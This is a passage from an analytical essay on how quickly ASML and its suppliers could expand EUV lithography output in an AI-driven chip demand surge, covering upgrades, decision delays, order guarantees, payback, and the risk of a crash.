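The 45% is the growth in the capacity that ASML adds each year, and chipmakers' total capacity will grow much more slowly. Suppose their EUV machines could process 100 units of work at the start of 2026, and that year's shipments add 20. Shipments in 2027 would then add 45% more, or 29 units, so total capacity would grow by 20% in 2026 and 24% in 2027.

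Newer chips also use up some of the gain, because the latest generations of DRAM have more layers that need EUV, and each extra layer requires another pass through the machine. If a wafer needed six passes instead of five, 45% more passes would be enough for only 21% more wafers. An extra EUV layer often replaces several passes through an immersion system, so the fab saves some time there.

Upgrading machines that customers already own adds capacity faster than building new ones. The upgrades need no extra cleanroom space, and ASML offers them for every version of its low-NA EUV and immersion systems. If chipmakers could speed up 200 machines by 10%, they would gain as much capacity as from 20 more machines of the same kind, which is how many extra systems ASML plans for 2027.

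ASML's forecasts suggest that upgrades met much of the increase in demand during the summer of 2026. In July it expected service and upgrade sales to grow by more than 30% that year, and in October by about 50%. On 2025 sales of €8.2 billion, the difference is up to €1.6 billion. Over the same three months, its plan for new machines stayed at about 65 low-NA EUV and 130 immersion systems. When customers wanted more capacity within the year, ASML could sell them upgrades but hardly any more machines.

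Upgrades have limits too. A fab has to stop a machine to upgrade it, and one analyst suggested that chipmakers might prefer to buy new machines for their busiest lines. Fouquet said customers wanted as many upgrades and new machines as possible. Once a fab has upgraded all its machines, it has to wait for ASML to develop another improvement. ASML plans new upgrades for 2027 and 2028, and customers have asked it to release them sooner.

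New machines will keep getting faster. ASML will introduce the F model in small numbers in 2027, so it will make more difference from 2028. ASML has also demonstrated a more powerful 1,000-watt light source, which it expects to allow about 330 wafers an hour by 2031, 43% more than the current model. The key immersion systems it ships in 2027 will also process 330 wafers an hour. A forecast of chip production that counts machines but ignores their rising speed will be too low.

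### Whether ASML hesitates less than it did

At times in 2026, ASML seemed willing to plan capacity ahead of demand. It prepared for 110 low-NA systems before it had the orders. It also included Elon Musk's planned Terafab, a chip factory in Texas, in its capacity plans for 2027 and 2028, according to Reuters' *ASML financial guidance includes Terafab plans, CFO says*.

A cautious toolmaker would ignore forecasts from a customer like Terafab, because a new chipmaker has no past forecasts to check against its purchases and the project could shrink or be delayed. Dassen didn't say how many machines ASML had allowed for Terafab. ASML might have counted a few early systems, or a large order weighted by a low probability. His remark strongly suggests that ASML considers demand from unbuilt fabs, but it is only weak evidence that ASML would build many machines for one.

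The preparations for 110 systems were also a cheap early step that even a company that feared a crash should take, and ASML would benefit from a shorter cycle even in a slump. They would be stronger evidence of ASML's willingness to take risks if they included a large building or parts orders that it couldn't cancel.

Customers had meanwhile removed much of the risk by ordering early and making down payments. Dassen said ASML hadn't received orders this far in advance for many years. With that many orders, even a company still as cautious as it was in 2025 would have expanded.

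ASML still aims to match demand, without the spare capacity that the newsvendor rule would imply. Fouquet said in July that "the whole goal of our supply is to follow that demand".

Higher prices may push ASML to build more. By October it had finished negotiating prices with its main customers. It expects some of the effect in 2027 and the full effect from 2028, and it is now choosing its capacity for those years.

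On balance, ASML became more willing to prepare early, but most of the change in its plans came from better information and firmer orders. Its attitude to risk may have changed little, which matters for a forecast because the company could again cut its orders to suppliers after one or two weak quarters, as it did in 2025.

### Separating choice from physical delay

The table combines the four parts of the delay for a 30% increase in output. ASML's record has no current figure for installing and qualifying a machine, so three to six months is an assumption.

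| Part of the delay | Evidence | Months | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing demand | Doubts in July 2025, record orders by January 2026 | 3–6 | Forecasts direct from cloud companies |
| Deciding | First plan for 2027 in April 2026, a higher one in July | 3–6 | Guarantees and early orders |
| Raising output | July 2026 to the middle of 2027 | About 12 | Parts and optics ordered in advance |
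| Installing | Assumed | 3–6 | Finished fabs and more installers |
| Total | | 21–30 | |

Chipmakers are therefore using the extra tools about two years after the first signs of a surge. A second increase of 30% would take about another year. If a customer's guarantee removed the time spent noticing the surge and deciding to expand, the delay would fall to 15 to 18 months.

The total delay would be shorter if its stages overlap. ASML can order the parts that take longest to make while it is still deciding how many machines to build, and a chipmaker can finish its fab while ASML builds the tools. A bigger increase would take longer. All these figures come from a period when ASML had room in its buildings and its suppliers had invested ahead of demand. Once that room and the suppliers' spare capacity run out, ASML will need new halls and Zeiss will need new production equipment.

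One way to tell whether a delay is a choice is to ask whether guaranteed orders would have prevented it. The delay in ASML's immersion tools began as a choice, because if customers had guaranteed their orders in mid-2025, Zeiss could have kept up its output and early 2026 would probably have been normal. By October 2026, the delay in low-NA systems was physical. Even if a customer had then guaranteed orders for another 15 for delivery in 2027, ASML probably couldn't have built most of them.

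Within months, a delay that a toolmaker could have avoided can become one that nobody can shorten. In January 2026, nobody could have fixed the immersion shortage quickly, although ASML could have avoided it the year before. An outsider who looked only at January would have blamed Zeiss's capacity and missed the forecast behind it. A customer that wants more tools in a given year should therefore offer its guarantee at least 18 months earlier, while the toolmaker can still decide whether to expand.

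Estimates based on published targets can be too high or too low. Between April and July, ASML raised its low-NA figures for both 2026 and 2027, so an estimate that treated the April figures as limits would have been 6% to 8% too low.

The 2022 plan led to the opposite mistake, because ASML fell well short of it. ASML made that plan three years ahead, without orders to fill it, whereas by July 2026 customers had already ordered nearly all of its 2027 output. A target for next year that firm orders already cover is therefore close to the minimum output to expect, unless a crash brings cancellations, while a target for several years ahead is closer to the maximum.

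Counting an announcement as output is also a mistake. In July ASML was investigating the second 30% increase and hadn't committed to it, so a 2028 forecast that includes 110 systems counts machines ASML may not build. The search for more than 110, which Xinhua reported in October, is even less certain to produce machines. Shipments are a better measure. ASML sold 113 new lithography systems of all kinds in the third quarter of 2026, up from 86 in the second, according to Evertiq. But the increase includes immersion systems that ASML was delivering late, so it overstates how fast capacity was growing.

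ASML's timetable may not apply to Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA or Tokyo Electron. Etching and deposition tools don't need Zeiss's lithography optics, so their makers may be able to raise output sooner. Competition also gives them a reason to decide faster. To estimate the delay for one of these companies, a planner needs four dates from that company's history: when its sales outlook improved, when it gave its suppliers higher numbers, when its quarterly shipments rose, and when customers began using the extra tools.

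If those companies were faster than ASML, an advanced fab would still have to wait for its EUV systems, but a fab making older types of chips could start sooner because it doesn't need EUV.

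## Applying the steps to a takeoff-scale surge in demand

By the end of 2026, chipmakers will own roughly 340 EUV systems. In a takeoff they might want to double that capacity within a year, which would take about 340 more. ASML plans to build about 85 in 2027.

### How many systems the surge would call for

If ASML increased its output of low-NA EUV systems by 30% a year from 65 in 2026, it would build about 186 in 2030 and about 590 in total from 2026 to 2030. If it doubled its output every year, it would build 1,040 in 2030 and about 2,000 over the same five years.

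Fabs use these machines for many years, so chip production depends on how many they have accumulated. In March 2026, Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that 250 to 300 were already in use. The table starts from 275 machines at the beginning of 2026 and assumes that fabs retire none.

| End of year | Installed if output stays at 65 | If output grows 30% a year | If output doubles every year |
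|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 340 | 340 | 340 |
| 2027 | 405 | 425 | 470 |
| 2028 | 470 | 534 | 730 |
| 2029 | 535 | 677 | 1,250 |
| 2030 | 600 | 863 | 2,290 |

Even if ASML doubled its output every year, the number of installed machines would grow by only 38% in 2027 and 55% in 2028. Slower growth would make little difference at first. If output grew by 30% a year, chipmakers would have just 14% more machines at the end of 2028 than if it didn't grow. Newer machines are faster, so chip capacity would grow somewhat more than the number of machines.

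### From machines to computing power

AI companies often measure computing power by the electricity their data centers draw. Patel estimates that the chips for one gigawatt need about 2 million EUV passes, where a pass is one trip of a wafer through an EUV machine. He bases this on Nvidia's Rubin processors, which take about 55,000 wafers made with a 3-nanometre process, 6,000 made with a 5-nanometre process, and 170,000 DRAM wafers per gigawatt.

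Each 3-nanometre wafer needs about 20 passes, for a total of 1.1 million, which leaves 900,000 for the 5-nanometre and DRAM wafers. Even if the 5-nanometre wafers also needed 20 passes each, they would account for only 120,000 of those. The DRAM wafers would then need between four and five passes each, which is plausible.

A machine that processes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time completes about 590,000 passes a year. Dividing 2 million passes by that number gives 3.4 machines per gigawatt, close to Patel's figure of 3.5.

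Those 3.5 machines can make chips for another gigawatt the next year, and the year after that. ASML's 65 machines therefore add 19 gigawatts a year (65 divided by 3.5) to what the older ones can already produce, so the world's total capacity is more than 19 gigawatts a year.

Patel expected about 700 installed machines by the end of 2030, enough for 200 gigawatts a year if they made only AI chips. On the same assumption, growth of 30% a year would give about 247 gigawatts, and doubling every year would give about 654.

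The weakest number in the estimate is the speed of 75 wafers an hour. ASML rates its current model at 220. Machines in fabs run slower than that, partly because many layers need more light than the rating assumes, and many of the machines are older models. But Patel said he was ignoring future gains in speed to keep things simple. At 110 wafers an hour, a gigawatt would need 2.3 machines, and at the full rated speed only 1.2. The figure of 3.5 machines per gigawatt is probably too high for 2030, so the machines installed by then could support perhaps 50% more computing than these totals imply.

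Demand could still exceed toolmakers' capacity. Patel says that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants 52 gigawatts a year by the end of the decade, and that Elon Musk wants 100 gigawatts a year in space by 2028 or 2029. Patel thinks Anthropic and Google will each need about as much as Altman. That comes to about 256 gigawatts a year for four buyers, not counting demand for other chips, such as those in phones. These are ambitions, though, and a toolmaker should discount them at least as heavily as a soft order.

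If EUV systems ran short, chipmakers could make AI chips with an older 7-nanometre process and immersion systems instead. Patel thinks this could happen if computing became valuable enough, but expects the chips would perform much worse and use more power. Toolmakers might then receive some of the extra demand as orders for immersion systems.

### Why Patel expected about 100 systems a year

Patel expected ASML to make about 70 EUV systems in 2026, 80 in 2027 and just over 100 by the end of the decade, even if its suppliers expanded very aggressively. He and Ahmad had criticised ASML in 2022 for expecting too much demand, but by 2026 he thought the industry expected far too little.

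Patel argued that companies in the chip supply chain have lived through booms and busts, and that few of them foresee demand for 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year. In his description, Nvidia builds for a little less than OpenAI and Anthropic know they need, and each supplier further along cuts the figure again, sometimes by half. When suppliers do decide to expand, they consider going from 60 machines a year to 100 a big increase, but Patel thought they needed to reach a couple of hundred.

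He also argued that the machines are too complicated for anyone to raise output quickly. An EUV system has four main parts: the light source, the optics, a stage that holds the wafer, and a stage that holds the mask, a stencil of the pattern. Each has its own long supply chain, and Patel put the total number of direct and indirect suppliers at more than 10,000. The optics contain about 18 mirrors per system, so sixty systems a year need only about 1,080. At that volume, Zeiss works more like a craft workshop than a mass producer. Patel guessed that fewer than 1,000 people there do this work, and new recruits can't learn it quickly.

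By July 2026, ASML was studying output of 110 low-NA systems in 2028, two years earlier than Patel expected it to pass 100. *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears* (Sterling and Vifflin, 2026) described this as a pledge to expand by 30% in each of the next two years, although ASML had committed itself only for 2027. Any relief was brief, and by October Fouquet was saying "we have to do more", Xinhua reported.

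Patel's figure of 80 for 2027 matched the minimum that ASML announced in April, so he may have been extrapolating from plans that companies made before they believed in the boom. Once orders arrived, ASML found a way to make more machines without a new building. In Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Fouquet said that the company had the space and "the recipe", and that the question was how fast it needed to act. This supports Patel's view that disbelief was holding output down, and casts doubt on a physical limit near 100.

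However, ASML hasn't yet built 110 machines in a year, and yearly doubling would require 260 in 2028. Patel's points about mirrors and skilled workers are a much stronger argument against 260 than against 110.

### The crash at the end of the surge

Because of the accelerator principle, tool orders would collapse if computing stopped growing, even if it didn't shrink. Growth could stop if electricity ran short, governments intervened or AI developers found ways to do more with the chips they had.

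The table shows what ASML might face in 2031 after each path if chipmakers replace 5% of their machines a year. That rate is probably too high for lithography.

| Path to 2030 | Built in 2030 | Orders in 2031 if installed machines grow 20% | Orders if they stop growing | Growth needed to keep orders level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output stays at 65 | 65 | 150 | 30 | 6% |
| Grows 30% a year | 186 | 216 | 43 | 17% |
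| Doubles every year | 1,040 | 573 | 115 | 40% |

Orders fall further after a larger surge. If growth stopped, they would fall by 77% after five years on the 30% path and by 89% after yearly doubling. At a replacement rate of 2%, they would fall by 91% and 96%, respectively.

The two paths differ even more if growth only slows. If chipmakers went on expanding by 20% a year, which is fast by ordinary standards, ASML would sell more machines than before on the 30% path but would lose nearly half its orders after doubling output every year. To stay busy after those doublings, a toolmaker would need its customers to keep expanding by 40% a year, with an installed base already nearly seven times as large as at the end of 2026.

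Deloitte is less worried about a fall in AI spending. It argues that AI chips are high in value but low in volume and use a small part of manufacturing capacity, so a decline in their sales would have relatively little effect on chipmakers and toolmakers. Patel's numbers give this some support. He expected America to add about 20 gigawatts of data centers in 2026, and making the chips for them would take about 70 EUV systems, a quarter of those installed at the start of the year.

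But AI can make up a quarter of chipmakers' capacity and still account for most of the growth in capacity, which drives toolmakers' sales. After several years of doubling, AI would also make up most of the total, so Deloitte's reassurance applies better to a bust in 2026 than to one in 2030.

Toolmakers could also lose sales that normally soften a slump. Even when chipmakers aren't adding capacity, they buy new machines to move to finer processes. A commentary in Fortune (2025) argues that each such move now costs more and delivers less, and that AI's promise justifies the expense. If that promise faded, chipmakers might delay moving to the next process as well as building new fabs.

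### How scarcity prices shorten the payback

A temporary surge can be enough to justify a new plant, because tools are worth more to customers while chips are scarce. Suppose a plant costs 100 and ordinarily earns 20 a year, so it takes five years to pay for itself. If it earned 60 a year during the surge, it would take 20 months. If higher prices doubled those surge earnings to 120 a year, it would take 10 months.

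The surge also has to last while the toolmaker builds the plant. Suppose the surge has a 20% chance of ending in any year, and the plant earns nothing after it ends. The table shows the chance that the surge lasts long enough for the plant to pay for itself.

| Yearly earnings during the surge | Payback after opening | Chance of payback if it opens in one year | Chance if it opens in three years |
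|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 months | 26% | 17% |
| 60 | 20 months | 55% | 35% |
| 120 | 10 months | 66% | 43% |

Opening a plant sooner improves its chance of payback more than charging higher prices does. A plant that takes three years to open has a 35% chance of payback. Doubling its earnings raises that chance to 43%, while opening it in one year instead raises it to 55%. Rearranging an existing cleanroom takes roughly a year, and building a new campus takes about three. A toolmaker might therefore sensibly rearrange a cleanroom because of high prices alone, but still want a guarantee before building a campus.

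The plant can be a good investment even if it probably won't pay for itself, because it would earn far more than its cost of 100 if the surge lasted. Ignoring interest, a plant earning 60 a year would bring in about 190 on average over ten years of operation if it opened after one year, and 120 if it opened after three. Both figures exceed the cost but fall short of twice the cost, the hurdle that some of the work Pindyck cites would set for an investment that can't be undone.

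So far, other companies have profited more from the scarcity than ASML has. Patel said in March that Nvidia and the memory makers were earning high margins, while ASML had never raised a machine's price by more than it had improved the machine. He also reported that some AI developers had agreed to rent Nvidia's H100, a processor several years old, for as much as $2.40 an hour, against a cost of about $1.40. ASML is now starting to benefit too. Its gross margin rose from 54.0% to 57.5% between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Evertiq, though volume and upgrades probably explain much of that.

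High prices caused by scarcity also tend not to last, since every new plant makes chips less scarce. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* says that the present boom, unlike that of 2000, combines extremely high growth in chip prices with low growth in equipment. It puts growth in the chip market at only 11% without the price increases, and attributes only part of those increases to the shortage. If this is right, chipmakers have not yet overbuilt as they did in 2000, but they are paying for their expansion partly with income that would disappear once supply caught up. A toolmaker should therefore assume the high margin for only the first year or two of extra output, and a lower one after that.

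### Would suppliers believe in the surge?

Patel thinks suppliers will go on doubting, but Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, expects that "capital would flood in" once AI can do the cognitive work that humans do (*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, 2026). Investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, prices of physical goods would rise, and idle factories would restart because production would be more profitable.

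His reason is that such investments would pay off quickly. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of someone earning $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. Buyers expecting returns like that could pay toolmakers much more and guarantee their orders.

Binder calculates growth from US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a more technical account of the method, explains that once machines do all the work, the limit on growth is how fast physical capital can reproduce itself. Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Allowing for construction time makes the doubling slower, but it still takes well under two years.

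That isn't a forecast of the first few years, which matter most to a toolmaker responding to a surge. Binder expects total production to take several years to double from today's level. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two, growing by about 19% a year and then 41%. ASML's planned growth of 30% a year, which would double output in about two years and eight months, lies between those rates. So although Binder expects an industrial explosion, this forecast gives little support to the path on which ASML doubles its output every year from 2026.

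Binder's method also leaves out the reasons toolmakers hesitate. He models the transition with a planner who divides each industry's output between consumption and new capacity, and who doesn't worry about being left with an idle hall when a customer cancels. The transition model also has only 71 sectors, too few to separate EUV mirrors from other precision equipment, so a shortage at Zeiss wouldn't appear in it.

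Vasco Grilo, who reposted an interview with Binder (Moorhouse, 2026) in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, thinks Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". Toolmakers would also find it hard to judge how likely one is. Under the newsvendor rule, a toolmaker that thinks a surge is unlikely has little reason to prepare for it, however large it might be.

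According to Forethought, the research group that published the interview, Binder also argues that competition makes restraint unstable, because a country or company that held back would fall behind its rivals. The same pressure could make cloud companies compete to secure tools, but it applies less to ASML, which has no rival in EUV.

Patel and Binder mostly describe different moments. Patel's suppliers must decide before the demand is obvious, while Binder's investors can already see AI doing people's jobs. Suppliers' response in 2026 fits this difference. ASML ignored talk of vast demand in 2025, then raised its plans repeatedly once customers placed orders.

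Patel's account of TSMC also suggests that binding orders matter more than belief in future demand. Nvidia secured much of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity by placing early orders that it couldn't cancel, perhaps with deposits. Google asked for more capacity later, and Patel says TSMC could offer it only 5% to 10% extra for 2026. Even for 2026, according to Patel, TSMC preferred to give capacity to makers of ordinary processors before makers of AI chips because it considered demand for ordinary processors steadier, a preference that limited its exposure to a crash in AI demand.

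### Four ways the surge could reach a toolmaker

The next table applies this evidence to low-NA EUV systems. Times are measured from when customers first foresee the surge. Figures marked "sourced" come from ASML's record and plans or from Patel's forecast, and those marked "estimate" are the author's judgement.

| What the toolmaker has | Delay before it decides | First extra output | Yearly growth in output |
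|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts only | 12–24 months (estimate) | 24–36 months (estimate) | About 10% (sourced) |
| Firm orders with deposits | 6–12 months (sourced) | 18–24 months (sourced) | About 30% (sourced) |
| Guaranteed purchases beyond the surge | 1–3 months (estimate) | 13–15 months (estimate) | 30%, then about 50% once new plants open (estimate) |
| State direction | 3–12 months (estimate) | 15–24 months (estimate) | 30%, then 40%–60% once new plants open (estimate) |

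The growth of about 10% a year with forecasts alone matches Patel's path from 70 machines in 2026 to slightly more than 100 in 2030. The delay of one to two years comes from the machine-tool model described earlier, in which a firm plans for about half of a lasting increase in orders after one year and three-quarters of it after two.

The row for firm orders follows what ASML did in 2025 and 2026. ASML took 6 to 12 months to notice the demand and decide, and expects to need another year to raise output. The 30% is the increase ASML plans for 2027 and was studying for 2028, so it hasn't happened yet. This row best describes ASML's present position because the company already had orders and deposits by mid-2026.

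A guarantee that outlasted the surge would remove most of toolmakers' reason to wait. Cloud companies could afford to give one. Patel estimates that 3.5 EUV systems cost $1.2 billion and support a gigawatt of computing that costs $50 billion. At about $350 million each, another 100 systems would cost $35 billion, or 6% of the $600 billion he expected Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft to invest in 2026. He says Google is already paying deposits on power turbines for 2028 and 2029, so committing to equipment makers years ahead would not be new to these companies.

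The guarantee would have to cover suppliers too, or Zeiss would still hesitate. If it did, growth of about 50% seems possible after the new plants open, slightly more than the 45%-plus rise in EUV system sales that ASML expected for 2026, when its suppliers had spare capacity. But the plants would take about three years. If customers signed early in 2027, ASML might build 215 to 250 systems in 2030, compared with 186 if output grew 30% a year. Chipmakers would then have only 3% to 10% more machines installed by the end of 2030 than under 30% growth, and most of the benefit would come later.

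State direction has the widest range of possible outcomes. Governments could do more than a customer by paying for idle plants, speeding up permits and moving skilled workers from other industries. But they could also do less, because ASML assembles its machines in the Netherlands with German optics and American light sources. Several governments would have to agree, which could take longer than signing a contract.

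Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* raises the possibility that authoritarian states would have a structural advantage in an industrial expansion. The obvious candidate in chipmaking is China, whose government has the most power to direct industry. But China starts well behind and can't yet make EUV machines, the most important tool. Patel expects it to have working EUV machines by 2030 but not to make many of them. ASML took five to seven years to get from a working machine to mass production. Patel guesses that China might also make about 100 older DUV systems a year by 2030.

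### What money and guarantees can't speed up

None of the four cases comes close to the 1,040 systems that yearly doubling would require in 2030. Money can get companies to start work and pay for several plants at once, but it can do less to speed up tasks that must follow one another. Zeiss has to install and adjust its equipment before it can make more mirrors. Experienced staff also have to stop some of their own work to train recruits, so hiring ten times as many trainees could at first reduce output.

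Chipmakers also face a delay. According to Patel, a fab takes two to three years to build, while Amazon has built a data center in eight months. ASML also has to take each finished EUV system apart, fly it to the customer in many loads, and reassemble and test it, which takes many months. If ASML suddenly doubled its output, it would need twice as many installers and twice as many fabs ready to receive the machines.

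Paying one supplier to expand is easy to arrange, but finding the next shortage among thousands of suppliers takes time.

AI might loosen some of these limits. Forethought describes an early phase of industrial expansion in which AI directs human workers. If AI could help a recruit at Zeiss learn in months what now takes years, growth in the last two rows of the table could be much higher. Patel's argument depends heavily on that training being slow.

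Upgrades already avoid most of the limits. In July ASML said much of its upgrade business was based on software, which takes little time on the machine and raises its productivity immediately. In the first year of a surge, upgrades could therefore add more capacity than any guarantee, because a guarantee would bring no extra machines until the second year.

### What would change the estimates

ASML's results on 27 January 2027 will be the first test. If ASML raises its plan for 2027 well above 85 low-NA systems, it needs less than the estimated year to increase output after deciding to expand. If it keeps the plan at 85 while orders grow, physical limits are probably holding it back.

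The investor day on 10 June matters more for the growth rates. A commitment to well over 110 systems in 2028 would mean that a 30% growth rate is too low for firm orders with deposits. A commitment for 2029 or 2030 that included new halls for EUV assembly would be even better evidence, because ASML would have to spend money it couldn't easily recover.

ASML's purchase commitments would show whether its suppliers have any lasting assurance. At the end of 2025, few of them reached more than two years ahead. If those longer commitments grew several times over, suppliers could plan for the higher growth in the third row even without a guarantee from cloud companies. A contract in which a cloud company promised to pay Zeiss or ASML for idle capacity would test that row directly, and the measured time from signing to the first extra mirrors would replace the weakest estimates in the table.

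If chipmakers instead began moving their 2027 deliveries into 2028 because their fabs weren't ready, they would have to wait to use the machines even if ASML finished them on time. The growth rates in the table would then overstate how fast chip production could rise. If chipmakers delayed because AI companies had cut their plans, ASML would have reason to stop its next expansion before paying for it.
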